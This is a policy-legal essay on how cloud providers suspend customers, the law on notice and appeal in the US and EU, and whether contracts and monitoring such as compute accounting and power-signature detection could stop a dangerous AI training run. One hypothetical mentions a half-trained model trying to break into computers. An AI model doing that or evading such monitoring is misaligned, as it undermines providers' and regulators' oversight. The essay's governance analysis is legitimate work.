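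However, the registrar GoDaddy dropped the Daily Stormer before Cloudflare did, and domain names are near the bottom of the stack. Networks even further down acted against Kiwi Farms. Vu and colleagues list Lumen, Arelion, GTT and Zayo among the companies that intermittently refused to carry the forum's traffic. All four are Tier-1 networks, a group of about 15 companies that form the core of the internet. The layer also can't explain why hosts differed from one another. Gab's host gave it 48 hours to deal with two posts, while Parler's gave it a day or two to move out.

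The severity of the harm helps explain the timing of the 8chan and Parler decisions, which both followed an attack, but it explains the other cases in the table poorly. Sources told reporters that the Israeli military had used its archive on Azure to plan airstrikes, which is probably the most serious allegation in these cases. Yet Microsoft gave the ministry the longest investigation and the narrowest suspension apart from Gab's. Railway got no warning, though nobody had accused it of hurting anyone. Microsoft couldn't see the ministry's files, which may explain its response, but Kiwi Farms was public, and people had linked it to suicides for years before Cloudflare blocked it.

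### Pressure and the customer's weight

Publicity and outside pressure could explain six of the nine cases: WikiLeaks, the Daily Stormer, 8chan, Parler, Kiwi Farms and the ministry. Cloudflare had served Kiwi Farms for years and blocked it 12 days after the Twitter campaign began. Squire found that in all four of her case studies, which include the Daily Stormer and 8chan, infrastructure companies did not consider acting until after violence or heavy publicity. In *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, the lawyer Venkat Balasubramani called it naive to think that current events and public relations had not influenced AWS. He added that AWS's treatment of Parler probably wouldn't look consistent with its treatment of other customers.

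Pressure may affect these decisions by threatening revenue. Platformer reported that while Cloudflare was still defending its service to Kiwi Farms, the security expert Alex Stamos predicted that someone linked to the forum would eventually kill someone, and that Cloudflare's business customers would then leave. This makes the effect of pressure hard to separate from the effect of the harm's severity, because a massacre increases both.

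Pressure doesn't explain why Google suspended Railway or SSLMate, although it seems to have helped SSLMate get its account back. It may not explain Microsoft's action against Gab either, since Microsoft acted on a complaint. Even where pressure seems to explain a decision, it doesn't reliably predict how far the company will go. Protesters wanted Microsoft to stop serving the Israeli military altogether, but Microsoft disabled only a few subscriptions.

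A customer's commercial or political weight explains how a company acts better than it explains whether the company acts. The ministry got a chance to answer and kept most of its services. Railway, a major customer, got its account back in minutes, while SSLMate waited from Friday to Monday. But Railway's spending didn't stop Google from suspending it. Parler had millions of users, and according to Parler, AWS was trying to sell it more services weeks before cutting it off. Gab was a much less attractive customer than Parler but got a fairer procedure.

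Whether a company looks hard at a customer often seems to depend on pressure, and the customer's importance sometimes affects how gently the company acts. This is plausible, but with four explanations for nine cases, some combination was likely to fit. A simpler possibility is that the response depends on the company. Microsoft was the only one to target particular posts or subscriptions, and it did so with both a fringe social network and a government. Its current AUP promises to suspend no more than reasonably necessary, but two cases seven years apart are too few to show that Microsoft usually acts this way.

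### The cases nobody hears about

A larger problem is that these cases are known through press coverage. Suppose that a provider suspends 10,000 accounts in a year, 9,990 of them for spam, fraud or malware and 10 after a public outcry. If journalists write only about the 10, anyone who relies on the press would conclude that an outcry preceded every suspension, when it preceded one in a thousand.

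Routine abuse is common enough for this to matter. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) counted 3,853 phishing domains on the network of the hosting company Unified Layer and another 3,291 behind Cloudflare, which relayed traffic for sites hosted elsewhere. The study's figures don't show how many of these domains were suspended, but each one gave some provider a reason to act, and hardly any will have made the news.

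The press also misses most refusals. If Cloudflare turned down a hundred requests to drop a site for each one it granted, the table would look the same. Press reports also leave out customers who get a warning, delete a file and carry on, so the short notice periods in the table may be unusual. Despite this selection, one case is enough to show that Google can switch off a major customer without warning, though not how often it does so.

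Three of the five companies publish figures that bear on this, partly because the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to report on content moderation:

- **AWS** publishes a yearly report under the Act. AWS's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers all of 2025, and the previous edition starts in February 2024. A separate publication, AWS's *EU Terrorist Content Online Regulation Transparency Report* (2025), covers terrorist material.
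- **Microsoft** has a 2025 report for Azure, one of 30 services for which Microsoft's *Report Summaries* lists separate reports.
- **Cloudflare** counts its voluntary terminations in its twice-yearly reports.
- **Google** reports in detail on its largest consumer services, but Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) doesn't cover Google Cloud.
- **Oracle** does not appear to publish any.

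Google's report shows how much a company can disclose when it has to. Google received 935,387 legal notices about content on Google Maps in the first half of 2025, nearly all alleging defamation, and the report also gives the number it handled without human involvement. A comparable figure for suspended cloud projects would largely settle whether mistakes like Railway's are rare.

Reports under the Act would probably not supply it even if every company filed one, because they count only action in the EU against information that customers store or publish. A sweep for cryptocurrency miners isn't obviously action against anyone's information, so the suspension of a company like Railway might never appear in them.

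### Who served misinformation sites in 2021

A researcher can avoid some of this bias by starting with a list of websites instead of a list of disputes. Han, Kumar and Durumeric (2022), in *On the Infrastructure Providers That Support Misinformation Websites*, started with 826 sites that the OpenSources project had labelled unreliable in 2017. They removed satirical sites and those that no longer worked, then looked up which company delivered each of the remaining 440 in August and September 2021. For comparison, they used 10,000 random sites from a list of the million most popular.

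Cloudflare delivered 34.3% of the misinformation sites and 19.6% of the comparison group. Amazon delivered 6.6% of the misinformation sites and Google 5%. Han and colleagues suggest that Cloudflare's permissive policies and its free protection against attacks may explain its share, and they found some evidence for the second reason. Of 11 Cloudflare customers whose attacks they could date, 7 had joined after being attacked, 4 of them within days.

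These figures are for 2021, before Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms, and no later study seems to have repeated the count. Cloudflare's large share also depends on which sites are counted. *No Calm in The Storm* (2021) traced 324 websites devoted to QAnon, a conspiracy theory that grew on 8chan, to 75 providers. It traced 58 of the sites to Automattic, the company behind WordPress, 53 to Google and 39 to Cloudflare. Cloudflare's 12% is below its share of ordinary popular sites in the other study. The two studies may have assigned sites to companies differently, but the contrast is a reason not to treat 34.3% as Cloudflare's share of objectionable websites in general.

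Han and colleagues also reviewed past removals and found that sites nearly always came back with another supplier. This conclusion also has a selection problem. It relies mainly on well-known sites such as the Daily Stormer and Parler, and 314 of the original 826 sites had disappeared or lapsed before the study began. If any of those closed because they lost their host, the closure went unnoticed. The researchers acknowledge that small sites might not be able to afford a replacement. BitMitigate, which took on the Daily Stormer, charged $159 a month for protection that Cloudflare offers for free.

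The researchers thought cutting off income might work better. Return of Kings, a men's rights site, stopped publishing in October 2018 after PayPal and most of its advertisers dropped it. Its owner said its income had fallen to less than a fifth of its peak. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal, and the Daily Stormer survived the same treatment by taking cryptocurrency.

### Neutrality, graduated duties and freedom of contract

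The fullest case for neutrality is Protect the Stack's *Why Infrastructure Providers Should Not Police Content*, a statement that EFF launched with a coalition of 56 rights organisations. It argues that companies below the level of public platforms should not act on content, with rare exceptions, because their tools are too blunt, the people who lose access often have no relationship with the company and so cannot appeal to it, and governments will demand to use any means of removing content that a company has. It also warns that a company working in many countries may end up applying the strictest country's rules everywhere. As an example of the harm, it describes how Cloudflare cited American regulations when it dropped a social network that hosted an Australian sex workers' collective.

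The table's scope column supports the point about blunt tools. The strongest objection concerns cases where everyone closer to the content refuses to act. Casey Newton agreed in Platformer that the police should have dealt with Kiwi Farms, but pointed out that in practice they don't stop such harassment. He argued that a company whose services help people plan violence should withdraw them without waiting for a law.

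EFF has partly answered this by narrowing its definition. It wrote that a business like Cloudflare should not claim "infrastructure" status when a site could stay online without it, and that the answer may depend on the site's resources. Kiwi Farms was still online when EFF commented on the block, so dropping it was arguably not the kind of censorship EFF fears most. But the rule is hard to apply, because Cloudflare would be infrastructure for a poor forum with determined enemies but not for a rich one, and it would have to work out which it was dealing with. The coalition's statement doesn't list its "rare exceptions", so a company that follows it still has to decide the hardest cases alone.

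Newton thinks a company has more responsibility for removing content the closer it is to hosting or recommending it, because it then knows more about the content and does more to spread it. Moderation also has different side effects at different layers. On the podcast Moderated Content, Cloudflare's Alissa Starzak argued that an internet access provider required to check every user for hate speech could not allow encryption.

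The principle doesn't settle actual disputes. Newton endorsed it and wanted Cloudflare to act sooner, while Cloudflare cited much the same principle as a reason not to act. A defender could reply that it works better as a guide to whom to approach first. If a Tidewater member threatened a councillor, she would complain first to the forum's staff, then to AWS, and to Cloudflare only if both refused. Each would require a more serious threat than the previous one did before acting. This would at least have obliged Cloudflare to contact the owner of Kiwi Farms. Each company would still have to judge how serious a threat must be to justify acting.

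The law professor Eric Goldman defended full freedom of contract in the post on Parler that he wrote with Balasubramani. He understood the worry about a powerful host dropping a customer for apparently political reasons, but didn't share it. AWS knew that people were using Parler to incite violence, and Section 230's protection from lawsuits does not cover federal criminal charges. AWS's own suppliers might also have required it to enforce similar rules. Balasubramani was more troubled by the outcome, but noted that a court order forcing AWS to host the posts might itself violate the First Amendment.

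But a company that is free to enforce its rules can also do so selectively. Goldman gives the example of AT&T, which about 20 years earlier had quietly agreed to let a paying spammer break its AUP, then cut the spammer off when the agreement became public. Goldman sees this as one more reason not to depend on a single supplier.

That is sensible advice, and Parler did find another host. But Railway had several suppliers and still went down everywhere, because it had left one essential system with Google. Protect the Stack adds that switching is rarely cheap, and that it doesn't help if every supplier refuses the same customer. Goldman gives convincing reasons for allowing AWS to stop serving a customer it considers dangerous. Those reasons are weaker support for cutting a customer off overnight, which requires an urgent danger or a real risk of prosecution. No one has suggested that Google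 faced either over Railway.

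## What notice, reasons and appeal the law requires

American law gives a suspended customer little protection beyond what the contract promises. In the European Union, a hosting company must explain a suspension by the day it takes effect, at least when the reason is something the customer stored. Neither system requires a cloud provider to get outside approval before cutting off a customer.

### Suing a provider in the United States

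Because the First Amendment restrains only governments, a customer dropped for its opinions has to find some other law that the provider has broken.

Section 230 makes it harder to challenge a cutoff in court. Under paragraph (c)(2), a provider isn't liable for restricting access "in good faith" to material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". The law covers any service that gives multiple users access to a computer server, so it protects cloud hosts as well as social networks. But in 2019 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled, in *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes*, that a company can't use the paragraph to excuse blocking a competitor's software for anticompetitive reasons.

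The paragraph is also about "material", so it fits a case like Railway's poorly. A provider that stops a suspected cryptocurrency miner isn't keeping anything violent or harassing from the public. But the provider may not need the paragraph's protection, because its contract already limits what the customer can claim.

Because liability is capped at a year's fees and lost income is excluded, a customer can realistically hope only for some of its money back or an order to restore the service. The order is worth more but is hard to get quickly, as Parler found in 2021. However, California's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that a company can't limit its liability for wilful injury, though it can for an ordinary breach of contract. Most Google customers have to sue in California, so to avoid the cap SSLMate would probably have had to show that Google harmed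 it on purpose and broke some duty beyond the contract. An error by a badly tuned fraud detector meets neither condition.

### Whether a state could make a host explain itself

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large platforms from suppressing users' posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court sent challenges to both laws back to the lower courts because nobody had worked out everything the laws covered. The majority also explained why Texas would probably lose over Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. Both platforms select and rank other people's posts under their own rules, much as an editor fills an opinion page, and a state can't order them to change the mix to make it more balanced.

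A company that has to carry someone else's speech can invoke this First Amendment protection "if, though only if" the requirement would disrupt the company's own expression. In earlier cases, a newspaper and the organisers of a parade met that condition, but a shopping mall that had to admit people handing out leaflets and law schools that had to admit military recruiters did not. The majority asked how the two state laws would apply to Gmail, Venmo and Uber, but left those questions open. It also did not decide whether renting out servers is expression.

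Renting out servers looks more like running the mall. A visitor to Tidewater sees Tidewater's posts and has no idea who else rents from AWS, so AWS isn't presenting a compilation that the forum could spoil. Cloudflare would have particular trouble claiming a message of its own because it has described itself as largely a neutral utility. A provider could answer that its AUP expresses its values, and that a company keeps its protection even if it excludes only a few messages. The justices accepted the second point, but in the context of companies that were compiling speech. A state therefore probably has more freedom to regulate suspensions by hosts than removals by Facebook.

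A duty to give reasons would be even easier to defend. Florida requires platforms to explain a removal within seven days. Texas requires an explanation at the time of removal and an answer to any appeal within 14 days. The U.S. Supreme Court told the lower courts to ask whether these duties "unduly burden" expression. An appeals court had thought that having to explain millions of decisions a day would be an undue burden, but a cloud company presumably suspends far fewer accounts.

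The Texas and Florida laws currently give cloud customers little help. The Texas law covers platforms whose users mainly post things for one another, which excludes AWS. Read literally, Florida's definition includes any large company that lets several users reach a server, but the duty to explain applies to users' posts, and a federal court blocked the law before it took effect. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton* listed the Texas case as ongoing in July 2026. CCIA (2025), a trade association, argues that the whole Texas law should be struck down because it mainly regulates curated feeds.

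Section 230 may override state rules as well. In July 2026 a federal appeals court held that it overrode another Texas law's requirement to monitor and filter what minors can see, according to Mealey's *Split 5th Circuit Affirms One Injunction, Vacates Another In Social Media Law* (2026). Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 limits only what the state government may do to restrict lawful computing, so AWS can still suspend a customer there.

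### The federal inquiry into "tech censorship"

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an inquiry into "tech censorship" on 20 February 2025 and asked for comments by 21 May (Broadband Breakfast, 2025). Some of its concerns apply to cloud suspensions. Digiday's *AI Briefing* quotes the agency's worry about "confusing or unpredictable internal procedures" that cut users off with little chance to appeal, which fairly describes what happened to SSLMate. The inquiry also covers many kinds of "internet services", according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *FTC Takes Step to End “Tyranny of Big Tech” with RFI*.

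*FTC Chair Requests Information on Big Tech Censorship* (2025), from another law firm, Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, called the FTC's request for information the smallest step its chairman could have taken and said such requests rarely lead to significant action. So far that looks right for infrastructure. By early December 2026 the FTC did not appear to have published any findings about hosting companies or proposed a rule on how they suspend customers.

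The agency has been more active in a separate investigation of alleged advertising boycotts against conservative websites. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Extends Ad Boycott Probe a Judge Said Violates Free Speech* (2026) reported that a federal judge ruled in 2025 that this investigation was retaliation against an advocacy group for its speech. The FTC also demanded records from NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of websites, but the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* lists that demand as dropped in April 2026.

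Since 19 May 2026, platforms covered by the federal Take It Down Act have had 48 hours to remove certain sexual images after a victim asks, FTC (2026) told the Senate. Cloud customers who appeal against a suspension have no comparable legal deadline to rely on.

### When an official's request becomes a threat

Officials sometimes want a provider to drop a customer they have no power to silence directly. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered an insurer leniency on unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices agreed unanimously that this would violate the First Amendment. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) points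 out that the NRA still had to prove its allegations, which the justices took as true because the lower court had dismissed the case early.

Officials may criticise a company's customers and try to persuade the company to drop them. They cross the line when someone could reasonably take their conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes this as a line between convincing and coercing. Courts usually consider four things:

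- the official's wording and tone;
- whether the official has power over the company;
- whether the company understood the message as a threat;
- whether the official mentioned any consequences of refusing.

No single factor is decisive. The justices relied on a 1963 decision about a Rhode Island commission that pressured book distributors. The commission couldn't impose penalties itself, but the distributors reasonably feared the consequences of ignoring it.

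On the known facts, WikiLeaks would have had a weak case over its removal from AWS in 2010. As a committee chairman, Joe Lieberman could make trouble for Amazon but could not fine it as a regulator could, and nobody has reported that his staff mentioned any consequences when they called the company. The case would look much stronger if the caller had managed Amazon's federal contracts and brought up their renewal.

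Even a customer with better evidence may get nothing. In 2025 an appeals court dismissed the NRA's claim against Vullo, ruling that she was immune from personal liability because earlier cases hadn't made it clear enough that such conduct was illegal. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that people who blamed the Biden administration for the removal of their posts couldn't sue, because they hadn't shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were responsible. A provider whose AUP prohibits "other serious harm" could easily say it was enforcing its own policy. The AWS agreement also allows AWS to terminate a customer at a government's request, so the customer's complaint would be mainly against the official, who can't restore the service.

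### What the Digital Services Act adds

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) accepts that providers are in principle free to choose their contract terms, but regulates how they use them. Its duties depend on what a service does technically:

| Duty | CDN that only delivers pages | Cloud host | Online platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Article 14:** clear terms, proportionate enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
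| **Article 17:** statement of reasons | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Article 20:** internal complaints system | No | No | Yes, unless it is small |
| **Article 21:** outside dispute body | No | No | Yes, unless it is small |
| **Article 23:** warning before suspension for repeated illegal content | No | No | Yes, unless it is small |

Article 14 requires providers to describe their restrictions on customers' content in plain language, including any use of algorithms and human review, and to tell customers about significant changes. They must also enforce those restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with regard to rights such as free expression. This protects customers more than most of the American contract terms do, because a customer could argue that suspending a whole account over one file was disproportionate even if the file broke the rules.

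Article 17 requires a host to send a statement of reasons when it suspends a service or an account because the customer's information is illegal or violates the terms. The statement must arrive no later than the day the restriction starts. It must set out:

- what the host has restricted and, where relevant, where and for how long;
- the facts it relied on, and whether it acted on a complaint;
- whether it used automated tools in reaching the decision;
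- the law or contract term concerned, and why the information violates it;
- how the customer can challenge the decision.

If SSLMate had been a French company and Google had suspended it over something it stored, Google would have had to explain the suspensions. This duty has exceptions for spam, for customers whose contact details the host doesn't have, and for removals that an authority has ordered, where a separate rule requires the provider to pass on the reasons. The explanation can come on the day of suspension, so it doesn't guarantee the customer any warning. Hosts also have a motive to act quickly, because once they know about illegal content, they keep their protection from liability only if they act "expeditiously".

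Articles 20 and 21 give users of online platforms appeal rights that cloud customers lack. A platform must accept complaints for at least six months after a decision and may not use software alone to decide them. A user can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide, though its decision doesn't bind the platform. These rules cover only online platforms, meaning hosts that also spread their users' information to the public. The European Union specified that cloud and web hosting services don't count as platforms when they serve as the infrastructure beneath someone else's website. A company that loses all its servers therefore has no right to an internal appeal, even though a person who loses one Facebook post does. Tidewater would owe its own members an explanation for deleting their posts, but with a staff of three it would be exempt from running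 a complaints system.

Cloudflare falls into more than one category. The recitals, the Act's explanatory notes, list a CDN on its own as an example of "caching", which means storing information temporarily to pass it on more efficiently. They also say that each service should be assessed case by case, according to what it does. Cloudflare would owe a statement of reasons for removing a photograph it hosts, but probably not for withdrawing protection from a site hosted elsewhere. If it blocked a forum like Kiwi Farms in Europe today, the forum's owner could complain that the block was disproportionate without having a right under Article 17 to know the reason for it.

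### Suspensions over private computation

Article 17 applies only if the provider acted because "the information provided by the recipient" was illegal or against the terms. It may therefore not cover a customer that has published nothing and is suspended for using the provider's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

The customer could argue that the mining program is information, since the customer uploaded it and the Act covers illegal information "irrespective of its form". The provider could reply that anyone may store the program, and that it objects only to customers running it. The provider probably has the better argument. A statement of reasons has to explain why the *information* breaks the terms, and the recitals justify this duty partly by the effect of removals on free expression, which is hard to connect with a mining operation. Article 14's requirement of proportionate enforcement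 also applies only to restrictions on information that customers provide.

A customer's right to a statement of reasons can depend on whether the provider describes the problem as prohibited content or as misuse of its service. Malware is a fairly easy case because the stored program itself breaks the terms. If a Dutch police force kept intercepted calls on Azure and Microsoft objected to the recordings, the force could probably demand a statement. Its right to one would be much less certain if Microsoft objected only to its use of transcription software. A provider that wants to avoid explaining itself therefore has some reason to describe a problem as misuse.

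### Contract terms and switching under the Data Act

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, doesn't depend on why a provider acted. Under Article 13, an unfair term about data doesn't bind a business customer if the provider imposed it without negotiation. A term is always unfair if it excludes liability for deliberate acts or gross negligence, and is presumed unfair if it stops the customer from getting a copy of its own data within a reasonable time after the contract ends.

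The law also presumes a term unfair if it allows termination at unreasonably short notice without serious grounds. Whether the notice is too short depends partly on how easily the customer could move. A provider that suspects a crime will claim serious grounds. The presumption could matter more when AWS or Google ends a contract on 30 days' notice without stating a reason, because 30 days may be too little for a company that has built its software around one cloud for years. Article 13 concerns terms about data, so how much of a general cloud contract it covers is still open to argument.

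Other articles of the Data Act make it easier for customers to leave. A provider can't require more than two months' notice of a switch. It must then normally complete the move within 30 days, keep the service running in the meantime, and give the customer at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027, it can't charge for the switch. But these rights begin when a customer decides to leave, and the Act doesn't make clear whether a suspended customer can give notice of a switch and require the provider to restore service until the move is complete.

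### One suspension in Ohio and Lyon

Two twelve-person firms, one in Ohio and one in Lyon, each pay AWS $2,000 a month to store training videos for their clients. AWS suspends both accounts after a complaint that one folder contains a pirated film. The complaint is wrong because both firms have a licence.

| | Ohio | Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| **Before Monday** | Only the notice in the contract | The same |
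| **On Monday** | A notice under the contract | A statement of reasons as well |
| **Answer to an appeal** | No legal deadline | No legal deadline |
| **Outside review** | Arbitration or a small claims court | A court, and a complaint to the regulator |
| **Data if the firm leaves** | As the contract provides | At least 30 days to collect it after a switch |
| **Money** | At most $24,000, without lost income | The same, unless AWS was grossly negligent or acted deliberately |

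The Lyon firm has an advantage on the first day. It learns which folder AWS objected to, whether someone complained and which rule AWS applied, so it can send the licence at once. The Ohio firm may get the same details, since AWS usually forwards the complaint, but no statute requires it to. The Lyon firm can also argue that AWS should have disabled one folder instead of the whole account.

Enforcing these rights would take much longer than a day. The firm can complain to Arcom, the French regulator, which would probably pass the case to its counterpart in Luxembourg, where AWS's European company is based. It can also claim compensation for losses caused by a breach of the Digital Services Act, although it is uncertain how the contract's liability cap would affect that claim. Under French commercial law, it could also seek damages from AWS for suddenly breaking off an established business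 relationship without enough written notice. AWS would answer that Luxembourg law governs the contract and that it acted because the firm had breached the contract.

If AWS had suspended both firms for suspected mining instead, the Lyon firm would probably have no right to a statement of reasons. It would still have its rights under the Data Act, but on Monday morning it would know no more than the Ohio firm about why it was suspended.

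### Promises to resist governments

None of these rules covers a government that orders a provider to stop serving another country. European officials began to worry about this in 2025, as relations with the Trump administration deteriorated. On 30 April, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised that if any government ordered the company to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe, it would contest the order "promptly and vigorously", in court if necessary. He said Microsoft would make the promise binding by writing it into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. It would also keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and arrange for European partners to take over if it lost in court.

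The promise is more useful than an ordinary statement of values because a government could sue Microsoft for breach of contract. But it only obliges Microsoft to fight an order, and Microsoft can still comply if a court upholds it. The promise also doesn't cover private companies like the firm in Lyon, or suspensions that Microsoft decides on itself under its AUP.

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court, but acknowledged that a sanctioned official had been disconnected after discussions with the court. Even a faithful reading of Smith's promise would not have required Microsoft to challenge the sanctions on Khan's behalf, because cutting off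 one person isn't the same as ceasing operations in Europe and the court isn't a national government.

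## Whether present terms could stop a dangerous AI training run

Customers have few legal rights in Europe, and fewer in the United States, when a provider suspends them over private computation. A provider that wanted to stop an AI training run would therefore be limited mainly by its own contract. A training run is the long computation, often on thousands of chips, that produces an AI model. To stop a dangerous one, a provider needs a clause that lets it act, enough knowledge to justify acting, and a way to end the run.

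Suppose a developer called Larkspur rents 25,000 AI chips from AWS on the standard terms. Outside scientists warn that the model it is training could help people make biological weapons, but Larkspur disagrees. No law forbids the run, nobody at the company wants to hurt anyone, and it pays its bills on time. The run will take 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations used to measure a run's size. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report runs above that size until the government rescinded it in January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*).

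### Looking for a clause

The AWS Responsible AI Policy probably doesn't apply, because Larkspur is running its own software on rented chips rather than using an AI service from AWS. The policy would more plausibly apply if Larkspur used SageMaker, AWS's managed service for building models. Even then, none of its prohibitions concerns training a dangerous model. The closest is the ban on using AI services to "harass, harm, or encourage the harm of individuals or specific groups", and training a model doesn't by itself harm anyone.

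The AUP applies to rented chips, but AWS customers break its rule on "other serious harm" only if they "threaten, incite, promote, or actively encourage" that harm. These verbs mostly describe things people say or write. AWS could argue that Larkspur promotes harm by making it more likely, but an arbitrator would probably read "promote" in the same way as "incite" and "encourage".

Google's general prohibitions have a similar gap, because they mostly cover conduct that is illegal, violates other people's rights or interferes with Google's services. One clause forbids customers from distributing viruses and other items "of a destructive or deceptive nature". That might cover releasing a model built to write malware, but not training it. The policy has no rule on training models, not even the models behind the AI agents it covers.

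AWS's power to suspend immediately is more promising because it doesn't require a breach. AWS only has to reasonably determine that the run poses a security risk or could expose someone to liability. Even a lawful run can lead to lawsuits if the model later helps someone carry out an attack, so it fits the wording of the liability ground. Larkspur would reply that nobody can be liable until someone releases or misuses the model, and that if a remote possibility of liability were enough, AWS could suspend any drug company.

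The outcome of this dispute would probably depend on the word "reasonably", so AWS's evidence would matter a great deal. A general worry about large models is weak evidence, but a test in which an earlier version of Larkspur's model gave working instructions for a pathogen would be much stronger. The security ground would fit best if the half-trained model had already tried to break into somebody's computers, for instance while practising tasks with internet access.

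AWS could avoid the argument by ending Larkspur's contract on 30 days' notice, which requires no reason. It could also end the contract immediately if a government asked it to. It is unclear whether AWS could drop Larkspur quickly without outside help.

### Cryptocurrency mining as a precedent

A provider could restrict training runs without having to show harm, as AWS does when it bans cryptocurrency mining. Google allows mining with written permission, as do CoreWeave and Fluidstack, which specialise in renting out AI chips. A similar clause could require written permission for any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the provider could make permission depend on safety tests.

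Bans on cryptocurrency mining are good evidence that a similar clause on AI training is possible, but weaker evidence that providers would want one. Much of the mining on large clouds is theft, so banning it costs the provider little, whereas CoreWeave's customers rent its chips for training. Mining is also much easier to define than dangerous training. A rule based on size would catch harmless large runs and could miss a small model trained specifically on biology.

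*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) suggested that providers add rules on safe AI development to their terms and enforce them without waiting for regulators. The public use policies of AWS, Google, CoreWeave and Fluidstack have no rule that mentions training dangerous models. An older policy from Nebius, another company that rents out AI chips, has a heading for mining but none for model training.

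The specialist companies do have broader general wording, which could cover Larkspur without mentioning AI:

- **CoreWeave.** CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) prohibits activities "harmful to others" and content that creates a risk to "public safety or health". The numbers that make up a trained model are arguably content. The list isn't exhaustive, and CoreWeave decides in its "good faith discretion", which requires it to be honest but not necessarily reasonable.
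- **Fluidstack.** Fluidstack's *Acceptable Use* (2025) forbids any use that "harms or may endanger minors or any other person". This requires no crime, no intent and no harm that has already happened.

If the scientists are right about Larkspur's model, the run very likely breaks Fluidstack's rule. But the rule would also cover a company training software for self-driving cars, since that software clearly may endanger someone. Fluidstack presumably wants such customers, so it would have to decide case by case which dangers to accept, and a customer can't tell from the policy what it would decide.

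### What AWS could see

AWS would know a lot about Larkspur's run before it began, because a customer who wants 25,000 connected chips has to ask for them. Heim and colleagues describe a method called compute accounting, in which the provider estimates a run's total computation by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the rental time and the share of that speed that customers normally achieve. The provider already has most of these figures for billing, and customers would find them hard to falsify.

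The result is an upper limit. A customer with enough chips for one run of 10²⁶ FLOP could instead carry out a thousand runs of 10²³, or spend the time answering users' questions with a finished model. Other records help to tell these apart:

| Record | What AWS could learn about Larkspur | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Bills and chip counts** | The most computing it could have done | Whether it did one large run or many small ones |
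| **Power use** | Whether the chips follow the rhythm of training | What the model is learning |
| **Network traffic** | Which machines work together, and whether outside machines take part | What the machines send one another |
| **Chip activity** | How hard processors and memory are working | Why Larkspur wants the model |
| **Code, data and test results** | Normally nothing | Most of the evidence about danger |

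The rhythm in the power readings comes from the repeated steps of training a large model. In each step, all the chips calculate together, which draws a lot of power, and then exchange results, which draws less. The cycle repeats about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated the readings of a meter outside a data centre's machines. With at least two readings a second and a false alarm rate of 1%, their method detected at least 96% of the training runs that operators did not try to hide.

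The 96% figure came from simulated readings, so it depends on how realistic the simulation was. Kimpson and colleagues also point out that any machinery with a similar cycle would set off the detector. Rahman and Tajdari tested real chips. They recorded nine routine measurements, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs of training, AI use and other computing. Their program separated training from everything else 98.2% of the time without seeing the model or its data. However, their largest tests used eight chips, and Larkspur has 25,000. A third study, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), identified genuine training from power supply signals in 94 to 100% of cases.

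Detection has improved since 2024, when Heim and colleagues had to rely on classifiers built for other purposes. Those classifiers were about 95% accurate, and the researchers warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a provider reported every alarm to a regulator. Detection is still less reliable when an operator disguises its work.

Better detectors would help AWS mainly with customers who lie about what they are doing. Larkspur isn't lying, and AWS could confirm from its bills alone that the run is about as large as Larkspur says. AWS needs to know whether the model is dangerous, and none of these methods measures that. Two developers could use the same software on the same number of chips, one to train a model on novels and the other on virology papers, and their power readings might look almost identical.

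Reading Larkspur's files would help AWS judge whether the scientists are right, but AWS generally promises not to, much as Microsoft's privacy rules kept it from reading the Israeli ministry's files. Even with the files, AWS might not find out, because developers learn what a model can do largely by testing it, and early in the run Larkspur itself may not know.

### Asking the customer

AWS's service terms also require a customer to provide information "related to Your Content" that AWS reasonably requests to verify compliance with the agreement. A trained model and its test results would seem to count as content if Larkspur stores them on AWS.

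Larkspur could challenge the purpose of the request by saying that its safety tests have nothing to do with compliance, since no term requires it to train only safe models. AWS could answer that it needs the results to decide whether the run poses a security risk. But a security risk gives AWS a reason to suspend a customer without creating an obligation for the customer. The separate duty to describe intended uses has the same gap as the rest of the AWS Responsible AI Policy.

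In practice Larkspur would be unwise to refuse, because AWS could more easily defend a suspension as reasonable if Larkspur stayed silent after scientists had published a detailed warning. AWS would be in a much stronger position if a rule required written permission for large runs, because AWS could then ask for whatever the permission depended on.

Larkspur might legitimately refuse because its methods are trade secrets. Some chips have a protected area that can confirm one fact about a computation, such as that a developer ran a certain safety test, without revealing the rest. In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought this could eventually let a provider check a customer's statements without reading its files, but nobody had yet fully proved the technique in commercial use.

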